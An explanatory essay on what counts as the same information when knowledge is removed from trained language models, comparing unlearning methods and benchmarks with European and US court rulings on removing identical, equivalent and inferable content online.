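# What counts as the same information when knowledge is removed from a trained AI model

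## What does it mean to remove information from a trained model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds chosen information, or acts as if it doesn't. Privacy law first motivated the field. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think this right also covers models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Copyright holders and people concerned with weapons have since become interested in unlearning too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counted 810 papers on the subject by December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

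Anyone who asks for information to be removed has to decide what counts as the same information. When a court orders an online platform to take down a defamatory post, for example, someone must decide whether the order covers a repost with two words changed. The question is harder for developers of AI models, because a model has no separate items to delete.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities from the text and a fixed set of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this with more batches, over billions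 or trillions of tokens. The adjustments are meant to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

Training on a sentence about someone's birthplace shifts a great many weights slightly, and a later batch on football or tax law shifts the same weights again, so no step stores a fact in a location of its own. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the result as one shared set of weights, any of which may be influenced by several sources. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates that a model can store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per weight. Whether a model learns a particular fact depends on the model's size and on how often the topic appears in the training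 texts. For scholarly references, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that a curve based on those two quantities accounts for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that factual associations sit mainly in one type of layer, but a model does not store each fact in its own separate place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different weights support the same fact when the task changes. *The Future of Facts* also recounts an earlier finding that further training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". Two sentences that any reader would take for one fact can therefore be stored in different weights, and a developer who weakens the first cannot be sure of having weakened the second.

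### Exact and approximate removal

The forget set *F* consists of the training examples whose content someone wants removed from the model. The retain set *R* is the rest of the training data *D*, on which the model should perform as well as before. The reference model is trained from scratch on *R* alone and serves as the standard for successful removal. An unlearning method starts with the original model, trained on *D*, and tries to produce something like the reference model without a new training run. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call the reference model the "retain model", while Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use "reference model" for the model before unlearning.

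Exact removal produces a model that is statistically identical to the reference model. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the distributions of models that each procedure could produce. The most straightforward method is to retrain without the forget set. Some methods organise the original training so that only part of it needs repeating, but developers cannot apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

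Approximate removal starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights until it resembles the reference model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, ask for comparable performance on the forget set and the retain set. Feng and colleagues distinguish a looser aim, which they call heuristic unlearning, where the model declines to produce the unwanted content. Such a model may still hold the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a model's last stage can suppress an answer almost completely while its internal stages still carry it. Bogen and colleagues treat removal and output suppression as separate goals, and observe that most methods for generative models aim at suppression.

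Gradient ascent is the simplest of the approximate methods. It reverses training on the forget set, changing the weights to raise the loss on those examples and make their text less and less probable. The loss has no upper limit, and the weight updates stay large even after the text has become improbable, so the damage spreads beyond the forget set. Zhang and colleagues saw the model's output turn to gibberish.

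As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation, which multiplies the gradient-ascent update by the factor 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β). Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as *p* falls; with β = 1, it is about 0.18 once *p* has dropped to a tenth of *p*₀. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the weights drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under this method, but in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent.

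The reference model depends on a prior choice of which texts belong in the forget set, so it is not a neutral standard. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much that choice matters. They trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced word for word when given the first half. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, yielded about 152,000 such passages. They deleted these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch, which is exact removal by the textbook definition. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages verbatim.

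Every surviving passage that Liu and colleagues looked up had near-copies in the original data that exact matching had missed. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a collected passage, survival fell to about 1%, and much of what survived was predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. This stricter filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

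### Six things that can survive

An invented case helps to compare the possible standards. The target fact, the single statement that someone wants removed, is that Nora Tesselby, a private person, has epilepsy. She writes novels as Clara Arrowfield and belongs to the Thursday group at the Halmer clinic, which admits only people with epilepsy. After a developer tries to remove the target fact from a model trained on text about all of this, at least six things may remain.

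| What may survive | In Nora Tesselby's case | Narrowest notion that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | "Nora Tesselby has epilepsy", from a copy on another website | Same wording |
| A rewording | "Tesselby suffers from epilepsy" | Same statement |
| A translation | "Nora Tesselby hat Epilepsie" | Same statement |
| An alias | "Clara Arrowfield has epilepsy" | Same statement |
| Two facts that together imply it | She belongs to the Thursday group; the group admits only people with epilepsy | Same consequences |
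| A skill that could rediscover it | Naming a likely illness from a list of someone's medicines | Same capability |

*Same wording* means that one text or image is an exact or nearly exact copy of another. Checking for this takes little computation, which partly explains why the criterion is popular.

Two sentences make the *same statement* if they say the same thing, whatever their phrasing or language. This is similar to what the EU Court of Justice calls equivalent content. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests for it by unlearning one form of a scientific claim and checking whether the other form has gone too. Aliases are a difficult case, since "Clara Arrowfield has epilepsy" discloses something about Nora Tesselby only to those who know that both names refer to the same person. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which uses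 the Harry Potter novels, records Lily Evans and Lily Potter as one person.

The *same consequences* standard also counts anything that lets someone deduce the target fact as the same information. Removal by this standard is called deep unlearning. Bogen and colleagues give an example in which one training text mentions that Carlos will attend a party at Susan's on Thursday, and another mentions that her home is in Philadelphia. A model can work out which city Carlos will be in that day, though no training text states it.

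Retraining a model without an article doesn't necessarily remove the facts in it. When Ghosal and colleagues compared their own method with retraining on Wikipedia, the retrained model still got some facts from a single deleted article right, presumably with the help of related articles. A few of these may be lucky guesses, since the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones.

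*Same capability* means that a person can do the same things with the model's help, whichever facts provide that help. Suppose a user pastes in a list of Nora Tesselby's prescriptions and asks what she is being treated for. A model with ordinary medical knowledge may answer correctly even if its training data never mentioned her. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model retrained without one person's records infers her state of health from similar people's records and the details in the user's question. This notion matters most for hazardous knowledge, where the worry is almost entirely about what someone could build, rather than about any one sentence.

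### Why deduction does not give an equivalence

In mathematics, an equivalence relation meets three conditions: everything is equivalent to itself; if *a* is equivalent to *b*, then *b* is equivalent to *a*; and if *a* is equivalent to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is equivalent to *c*. Such a relation sorts everything into separate groups, so "remove whatever is equivalent to this" clearly means removing everything in one group. Being an exact copy is an equivalence relation. So is making the same statement, at least in principle, if that means each sentence implies the other. Being a near-copy can fail the third condition, because a chain of small edits can lead from one text to a completely different one.

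Deduction fails the second condition because it runs one way. "Nora Tesselby has epilepsy" implies "Nora Tesselby has a neurological condition", but the reverse does not hold. Xu and colleagues define an ideal forget set as the original texts plus all their "semantically equivalent variants". Their examples of variants are "paraphrases or logical entailments", and they use a single equivalence sign for both. Taken literally, this definition would make "Nora Tesselby has epilepsy" equivalent to "Nora Tesselby has migraine", because both entail that she has a neurological condition. For single statements, their method generates only rewordings, which is a sensible way to pursue "same statement" but does not address entailments.

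Deduction can also require several premises. Nora Tesselby's membership of the Thursday group and the group's admission rule together imply the target fact about her health, but neither implies it alone. Someone who checked the training data one sentence at a time for that implication would therefore leave both in. Removing either premise blocks the deduction, so the notion of same consequences does not by itself determine which one to remove. The developer has to choose between removing a fact about Nora Tesselby and removing a fact about a clinic, which other patients may have good reason to look up.

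### Too narrow and too wide

Defining the information too narrowly leaves it in the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confess What You Know* using TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 authors, then used gradient ascent to remove five of each author's ten facts. The average probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the targeted facts. It fell to 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors and to 0.658 for facts about unrelated authors. Because the drop was only slightly larger for the same authors than for unrelated ones, the method had not specifically removed the model's other knowledge of those authors.

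Trying to remove too much also does harm. In a second run, Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned. This barely improved removal of the listed facts (0.292 against 0.312), while the figure for unrelated authors dropped to 0.412. The experiment tested only one kind of excess and one rather crude method, but milder methods also damage more than intended. When Ghosal and colleagues unlearned single Wikipedia articles, both gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation degraded facts shared with related articles about as fast as facts found only in the target.

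An attempt to remove information can leave much of the target in place and also remove information that was meant to stay. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) asked what a developer should put in the forget set to stop a model from reciting a song. They found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and elsewhere in a computer program and a sandwich review. They then tried to suppress 50 songs and books in each of six models, using forget sets gathered by keyword search. In one trial, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by an average of 21% for the targeted works and 23% for works they had not targeted.

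Under the widest notion of what to remove, a developer would have to stop the model from guessing epilepsy from Nora Tesselby's prescriptions. That would mean removing its knowledge of what those medicines are for, so the model could no longer answer questions about their use from any patient or pharmacist.

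## When do courts treat a new post as the same as a banned one?

A US statute on intimate images extends the removal duty only slightly beyond the original post, while European judges extend such duties further.

### Identical copies in US law

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person in them, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to run a removal procedure. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must remove the image and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

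This is the same-wording standard applied to pictures. The Act does not define "identical", so a court may have to decide whether a smaller or recompressed version of an image qualifies. A cropped or mirrored version would be hard to call identical. The word "known" is also awkward, since nobody needs to identify a copy they already know about. It probably means that platforms don't have to run an open-ended search for copies no one has noticed. The person in the image can send a new request for each altered version she finds.

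### The EU Court's test for equivalent content

In April 2016 a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens, who wanted refugees to keep their minimum income. Facebook added a preview with a photo of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who then led the party in parliament. The user's comment called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and called her party fascist. Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete the post, and sued when it did not.

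A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop distributing her photo alongside these insults or others with an equivalent meaning. The appeal court upheld the order for identical wording, but limited it for equivalent wording to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention.

The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether a national court could order a host to remove identically worded posts, either by the same user or by anyone, in one country or worldwide. It also asked whether a national court could do the same for posts with an equivalent meaning and, if not in general, whether it could at least require removal once the host knew of an equivalent post. The EU Court of Justice decided the case, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18), in October 2019.

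The Court said a removal order could cover identical content, whoever had posted it. It also found that EU law does not rule out a worldwide order, as long as the national court respects international law.

The Court held that an injunction may also cover equivalent content, meaning posts whose message remains essentially unchanged. It reasoned that a defamatory statement is unlawful because of its message, and that the particular words matter only because they convey it. If an injunction covered only the original wording, a user could get around it by changing a few words, and the victim would have to sue repeatedly.

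The Court attached two conditions. First, the injunction must name the elements the host is to look for, such as the name of the person concerned, the circumstances of the original infringement and content equivalent to what the court found unlawful. Second, any differences in wording must be small enough that the host does not have to assess the new post independently. The Munich Higher Regional Court repeated the second condition in *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), so German courts still apply it.

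Suppose another user writes that Glawischnig-Piesczek is "an oaf, and corrupt". This is equivalent content, because the message is the same and software could find the post. Suppose a third user writes that she "knows which envelopes to open". Many readers would take this as an accusation of corruption, but somebody has to interpret it and then judge whether it is the same accusation or a new one with some basis in fact. This post probably falls outside the order, even if it does as much harm.

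### How the general monitoring ban sets the limit

The ban on independent assessment comes from a rule about hosts and has little to do with what a post means. Article 15 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, forbids member states from imposing a general duty on hosting services to monitor what they store. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act now contains the same rule. The directive's preamble allows monitoring "in a specific case", and the Court had to fit its injunction into that exception.

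To find every post that repeats an insult, a host must compare the insult with everything its users post, which is not obviously compatible with Article 15's ban on general monitoring. The Court accepted this because the host searches only for elements that a judge has already listed, and can leave the search to automated tools. If employees had to weigh each result, the host would be judging its users' speech itself, which is much closer to general monitoring.

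So two posts can make the same statement and still not be equivalent content, because recognising that they match would take too much thought. The legal category depends partly on how good the software is, and better language software would presumably widen it without any change in the law.

In 2020 the Austrian Supreme Court applied the ruling and upheld the order against equivalent statements. It asked whether a layperson could recognise the equivalence at first glance, or whether technical means such as filter software could establish it. These two tests can give different results, because a layperson can immediately see irony that a filter misses, and a filter can match a picture that a person would have to study closely.

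### A false quotation in many versions

The difference matters in the German case of Renate Künast, a Green politician and former federal minister. In a 2010 television discussion, the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's Turkish surname wrong, and Künast told him that integration begins when he, as a German, remembers the guest's name. According to *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026), someone apparently altered this remark, and by 2015 an invented version was circulating on Facebook as a meme with Künast's photo, name and party. In the meme, integration begins when he, as a German, learns Turkish.

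Künast reported one copy to Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2021. Meta replied that it saw nothing unlawful in it. On 1 April her lawyer wrote that the quotation was false, named a second copy, and demanded that Meta block identical and equivalent memes across the platform. She sued later that month. The Frankfurt Regional Court's judgment, LG Frankfurt (2022), records what happened to each copy she named.

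| Copy | How it differed from the first | When Künast named it | When Meta blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | – | 28 February 2021 | By 12 April 2021 |
| Post 2 | A word underlined in red, an added sentence, an abusive caption | 1 April 2021 | 5 May 2021 |
| Post 3 | Black bars above and below, a hostile caption | In her claim, April 2021 | 10 June 2021 |
| Post 4 | A long caption presenting the quotation as her demand | In her claim, April 2021 | 17 August 2021 |
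| Posts 5 to 7 | Other hostile captions | 5 January 2022 | By 18 January 2022 |

Many other versions were in circulation. Users had changed the resolution, cropped the picture, applied colour filters, drawn frames, added or removed bits of text and quotation marks, and introduced typing errors. Some versions differed by only a few pixels, which no viewer would have noticed.

Platforms identify known images by their hash value, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the image file. If two files have the same hash value, the images are the same, but changing a pixel can produce a different value even though the two pictures look exactly alike. A platform that blocks only matching hash values will therefore miss most of the variants Künast complained about.

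Both sides agreed that the platform can get round this by requiring a less exact match between hash values, so that the search also returns similar images. Some of the results will have nothing to do with the case, such as another meme built on the same portrait, so a second round of software checks them all. For this, the judgment mentions PDNA, an image-matching program, and optical character recognition, which reads the words in a picture and can check whether the invented sentence is there.

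### What "core-identical" covers

German courts have long treated an injunction as covering every "core-identical" variant of the banned act, meaning any variant that still expresses what was characteristic of the original violation. Otherwise, a defendant could obey the order to the letter and do nearly the same thing again. The doctrine is familiar from unfair-competition law, where it bars advertisers from merely rephrasing a forbidden claim. LG Frankfurt observed that people hardly ever repeat an act in every detail, so an order limited to exact repeats would protect nobody.

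The outcome then depends on how the court describes the core. LG Frankfurt described the wrong as creating the impression that Künast had said the sentence, so all memes that create this impression are core-identical, whatever their layout, spelling or file data. If the court had described the wrong as displaying one particular image, a version with black bars might have counted as a different image.

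The order is still narrower than the full same-statement standard. It concerns memes that combine Künast's photo, her name and the invented sentence. A plain text post claiming that she said it would make the same statement, but the order's wording does not seem to include it. The court did not consider translated memes, which are harder to classify. A translated meme would give its readers the same false impression, so it ought to share the core, but a program searching for the German sentence would miss it. The order also does not cover posts from which a reader could only infer that someone had attributed such a view to her.

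Because the core is defined by the impression a post gives, a caption can also take a shared image outside the ban. LG Frankfurt held that a Facebook post is not core-identical if the user's caption tells readers that the quotation is invented, since the post then no longer suggests that Künast said it. Künast had written this exception into her application, but the court considered it redundant because it already followed from the ban.

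Courts can therefore treat two files as the same even if every byte differs, and the same file can be lawful on one user's page and unlawful on another's, depending on what the person sharing it does. Fact-checkers had already labelled Post 2 a "false quotation", but its own caption was abusive, and Künast still demanded its removal.

### Meta's objections

Meta argued that "core-identical" was too vague, and that the order would postpone the real dispute until somebody tried to enforce it. The court accepted that some of the argument would move to the enforcement stage, but thought this unavoidable if victims were to have any effective protection. As a safeguard, a court can fine Meta only for breaches that are its own fault. The maximum fine is €250,000 per breach.

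Another objection was that a host is responsible only for posts whose web addresses the victim has supplied. LG Frankfurt found no such requirement in the case law. A complaint has to make the violation easy to recognise, and the letter of 1 April did so by giving an example and explaining why the quotation was false. Künast did not have to repeat the complaint for every copy.

Meta said that it could safely automate removal only for images that had no caption and very similar hash values. The court noted that Meta had already begun voluntarily detecting and blocking "almost identical" versions in Germany. Captioned memes were no harder to find, but both sides agreed that software could not judge whether a caption made the post lawful. A person had to decide that, and Meta had offered no evidence that it lacked the technical or economic means to have people make such decisions. It had argued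 only that the law could not require them.

This last point mattered most because it rested on the EU Court's test. Meta argued that if an employee has to read captions, the company is making the independent assessment that EU law rules out, for a service with 2.9 billion users. The court replied that employees would see only the candidates left after filtering. The judgment had already settled that the false quotation violated Künast's rights, so employees would only have to check whether a post spread it as genuine. Meta has to make the same check whenever a user reports a post.

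The reply is persuasive about numbers but weaker on the word "assessment". LG Frankfurt took the EU Court to mean an assessment of whether the message is unlawful. But the EU Court's condition concerns the content of the new post, and the court assumed that hosts could use automated tools. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), a 2022 ruling on copyright upload filters, the EU Court again said that platforms need not block material if they could establish its unlawfulness only by an independent assessment. It had in mind lawful uses such as quotation and parody, which resemble the debunking caption quite closely. The ruling does not settle the question, though, because the case involved no earlier judgment against a particular use of a work.

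LG Frankfurt's answer also doesn't cover the period before a judgment against the platform. The court awarded Künast €10,000 in damages because Meta had failed to search the platform after the letter of April 2021. Künast had won cases against individual users who spread the quotation, but there was no judgment against Meta yet. Meta's duty in that period depended on how obvious it was that the quotation was false.

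The order covers only memes that are on the platform when the judgment becomes final, because Künast limited her demand to those. Meta therefore does not have to screen new uploads. The case is still pending, so the judgment is not yet final.

### The appeal and the questions to the EU Court

In January 2024 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court largely upheld the decision but cancelled the damages. It also argued that Meta should do the searching because Meta can see posts in closed or private groups that victims cannot. The Munich Higher Regional Court later endorsed this argument.

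Meta appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. HateAid, an organisation that supports people facing online abuse, backed Künast's claim. Its statement *Letzte Instanz BGH* (2025), released on the day of the first hearing, presented the case as a chance to settle what platforms must do to delete illegal content. But on 18 February 2025 the judges suspended the proceedings to wait for the EU Court's decision in another case, *Russmedia* (Etteldorf, 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*).

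That decision came in December 2025, and the Federal Court of Justice held a second hearing on 27 October 2026. Both the injunction and the damages were on the agenda, according to Schebitz (2026), in *BGH verhandelt Haftung von Facebook für Falschzitate*. Künast told the judges that a private person cannot hire 30 people to look for equivalent posts around the world. The court suspended the case again the same day, this time to refer its own questions to the EU Court.

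The questions concern six points. An agency report, Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook*, describes the main ones:

- Is the operator of a social network fully responsible under data protection law for what users post without editorial control?
- Does such an operator benefit from the E-Commerce Directive's limits on liability?
- By which criteria does a social network qualify as a hosting service?
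- When content resembles something unlawful, must the operator check it only automatically, or also by hand and on its own judgement?

Meta and LG Frankfurt disagreed about the last question. If the EU Court answers "only automatically", EU law will treat posts as equivalent only when software can recognize them as such. If it allows manual checks, courts can define equivalence by what readers would understand from a post, but moderators will have to review posts. Künast's lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, told Nicolaus that he welcomed the referral because courts in other European countries would follow the answer too.

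The answers to the first three questions could make the fourth less important, because a limit designed to protect hosts may not apply to Meta if it is not entitled to a host's protection.

### Fake accounts that do not exist yet

OLG München had meanwhile dealt with a case in which the banned item was a whole profile. Several social media accounts impersonated the claimants by using their names or photos, and some listed one claimant's workplace or professorship. The claimants reported the accounts through the platform's forms in late March and early April 2025, and sent a formal warning on 11 April. The defendant, the same company as in Künast's case, deactivated the accounts between 30 April and 6 May, after a lower court issued an interim injunction.

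Meta then argued that there was nothing left to forbid, because the accounts were gone, it had no plans to restore them, and the order applied only to the web addresses it listed. OLG München rejected this argument on 20 January 2026. A newspaper that deletes its own article can credibly promise not to print it again, but the fake accounts are created by Meta's users, who had already done so several times. The injunction therefore also covers future accounts at other addresses if they are identical or core-identical to the old ones, and the claimants do not have to complain again first.

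This covers a longer period than the Frankfurt order, which is confined to memes present on a single date. The Munich judges were cautious about scope, however. They left open whether the claimants could have obtained a ban on every future fake profile, and said this might be doubtful. They noted that the Federal Court of Justice had suspended Künast's case even though her order was much narrower.

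There must then be some fake profiles of these claimants that are not core-identical to the ones in the case, but the court does not explain how to tell them apart. The variants of the meme all shared one invented sentence, whereas fake accounts share only a name or a face and the pretence that the person runs the account, which practically every fake has. It is unclear whether a new profile with a different photo and no mention of the professorship would count as core-identical, and a Meta employee would have to decide that first.

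The court also listed accounts that might be lawful despite using the same name or picture: a namesake's account, an account that uses the photo for justified satire or art, and a page where other people openly discuss the claimants' public work. The claimants did not have to rule these out in their complaint, because Meta either knows who runs its accounts or can find out.

### Weaker protection for hosts

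*Russmedia* (C-492/23), the decision the German judges had waited for, arose from an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace. An unknown person had posted it in a woman's name, with her photos and telephone number, falsely claiming that she offered sexual services. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The operator looked safe from liability under the E-Commerce Directive because it had acted quickly once it knew. The EU Court instead decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation, holding that the operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and had duties before anyone complained. Datenschutz Hamburg (2026), guidance from that city's data protection authority, explains these duties for commercial advertisements. An operator may need measures, such as checking the advertiser's identity,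 to ensure that sensitive personal data appear only lawfully. If the sensitive data are about someone other than the advertiser, the operator must check whether that person has consented or another legal exception applies.

The EU Court also held that the operator could not rely on Articles 12 to 15 of the E-Commerce Directive to avoid these duties. Article 15, which bans general monitoring, was the basis for the limit on independent assessment in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. A host may therefore be unable to argue that a variant takes too much judgement to recognise when the victim can base her claim on data protection law. The *Russmedia* duties go well beyond equivalence, because the operator has to look for a kind of content whether or not a court has ever banned anything like it.

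It is unclear how far this ruling reaches. The case concerned advertisements on a marketplace and data about a person's sex life, which the regulation protects especially strictly, as it does data revealing political opinions. An invented quotation about integration might qualify even though it is false, since the advertisement in *Russmedia* was also untrue. But a marketplace can check a limited number of advertisements, while Facebook cannot check billions of posts in the same way. Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026) predicted that the ruling would affect Künast's case, and the Federal Court of Justice's question about data protection suggests that it has.

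Two further decisions in 2026 concerned the same protection. In July, the EU Court ruled on YouTube channels that advertised gambling (C-421/24). According to kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), the exemption for hosts does not apply when a platform shares advertising income with a channel's owner and reviews the channel's main content in doing so. The platform has already assessed such channels for business reasons, so it is harder to argue that a court could not ask for another assessment.

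The other decision, of 16 June, joined the cases of *WebGroup Czech Republic* (C-188/24) and *Coyote System* (C-190/24). French law requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages and prohibits driver-assistance services from reporting certain roadside checks. The companies argued that, under the directive, only the country where a service is established may regulate it in this way. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment* (2026) page, the Court also examined when operators can be liable for information they store and circulate. The roadside rule is indirectly relevant to equivalence because it identifies forbidden messages by their subject, so a service can comply without comparing them to an original post. Giving national law more room to define content this way reduces a claimant's need to prove that two posts are the same.

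### Lawful posts that look the same

Critics of broad removal orders worry that platforms will delete lawful posts. Platforms have an incentive to delete in doubtful cases, because leaving a core-identical meme online risks a fine, while wrongly deleting a post usually has little consequence for them. The Take It Down Act strengthens this incentive by shielding platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith and it turns out to be lawful.

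People trying to correct the record are among the most likely to lose posts this way. A fact-checker who reproduces the Künast meme to debunk it uses the same photo and sentence, so both image matching and text recognition will flag the post. In the 2022 copyright case, the EU Court held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression and information.

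Another objection is that the users who post variants are not parties to the lawsuit, and no judge hears their side before the platform removes their posts. The Digital Services Act offers some remedy afterwards, since a platform must normally give users its reasons and a way to complain. But if a post is about current news, a successful complaint a month later may not help much.

Meta argued before LG Frankfurt that free expression should let people debate the statements and positions of a prominent politician like Künast as openly as possible. The court answered that an invented statement prevents that debate, and that nobody has a legitimate interest in attributing words to someone who never said them. Meta also suggested that the violation was less serious because her real remark made a similar point. The judges rejected this. Künast had actually asked a man to get a colleague's name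 right, while the invented quote had her telling Germans to learn Turkish.

Künast argued that manual checks of doubtful cases protect free expression, since a moderator can leave up a debunking post that a filter would remove. Meta's main argument against requiring those checks is the ban on general monitoring, which is also meant to protect users' speech. If the EU Court sides with Meta, national courts could still avoid deleting lawful posts by limiting their orders to images without captions. All six variants that Künast named in her case had captions, so under such an order each would have stayed online until she found and reported it herself.

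## When does the law count what can be worked out as well as what is said?

An order to remove equivalent content usually doesn't cover a post whose insult readers have to work out. Some other areas of law cover information that nobody has stated but that can be worked out, which brings them closer to the same-consequences standard. Lawmakers and judges in these areas have had to decide whose deductions count and how much effort a deduction may take.

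### A spouse's name on a public website

Lithuanian law required people in public service, and the heads of bodies that received public money, to declare their private interests. The country's Chief Official Ethics Commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. One of these heads, OT in the court papers, filed no declaration, and the Commission found that he had broken the law. He challenged the finding, and a court in Vilnius sent questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered them in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20.

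One question concerned Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing especially sensitive data unless an exception applies. A spouse's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can usually tell from it whether the spouse is a man or a woman, and so infer both partners' sexual orientation. The Court had to decide whether data count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive information only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

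The Court held that publishing the spouses' names counted as processing sensitive data, although the wording of Article 9 made this difficult. The article covers data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that "revealing" fits indirect disclosure, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. Read literally, the article would cover an inference about someone's politics but not one about their sexuality. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR itself defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and because a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

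In the invented case of Nora Tesselby, a membership list for her Thursday group is health data under the reasoning in *OT*, even if the list never mentions epilepsy. The rule that the group admits only people with epilepsy isn't health data, because it isn't about any identifiable person. A developer choosing which premise to remove therefore has a legal reason to remove the one that says Nora belongs to the group.

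Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* called the judgment a very broad interpretation that was likely to have a significant impact on organisations. The law firm Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* pointed out that the Court could have read "concerning" more narrowly, since Max, Alex and Pat are just names and do not concern anyone's orientation. Deducing orientation from a partner's name can also fail. Alex may be a man or a woman, and even a name that clearly indicates gender would mislead readers about a bisexual man married to a woman. The Court asked only whether the data were "liable to disclose" sexual orientation, and set no minimum degree of certainty.

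The Court of Justice of the European Union also considered whether Lithuania could require publication at all. It was concerned that a potentially unlimited number of readers could combine the published items into a detailed picture of someone's private life. It suggested that the website could mention simply a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", along with that person's relevant interests. Citizens could then still see that an official's household had a stake in a company, but they wouldn't have the partner's name, from which they could deduce other things.

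### When a person counts as identifiable

In *OT*, readers knew who the person was and could deduce the sensitive fact. People can also start with a fact and work out whom it describes. The GDPR covers only information about an "identified or identifiable" person, so whether it covers a record without a name depends on how hard it is to work out whose record it is.

According to the regulation's preamble, one must consider all the means that the organisation controlling the data, or someone else, is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person directly or indirectly. Cost, time and the available technology all matter. The Court does not count a method if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality because the law prohibits the method or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

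The facts needed to identify a person do not have to be in one place. In *Breyer* (2016), a website operator stored visitors' IP addresses, while the visitors' internet providers knew their names. The Court treated the addresses as personal data because the operator had legal means of obtaining the missing information. In *OC v Commission* (2024), an EU body issued a press release about someone without naming them. The Court examined whether readers could identify the person by combining it with information on the internet.

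In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), case C-413/23 P, the Court held that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), describes the background. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a code that only the SRB could link to a name. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them.

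The EDPS argued that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. The Court disagreed, holding that the comments were personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte. The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, attaches two conditions: Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, interprets the ruling as confirming that identifiability is relative.

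The EDPS had warned that organisations could use such a rule to take data outside the law's protection. The Court replied that the data's status can change again. If Deloitte passed the comments to a third party that could match them with names, they would be personal data for that transfer and for whatever the third party then did with them. The SRB also lost on its duty to inform people, because this duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back to consider the SRB's remaining argument.

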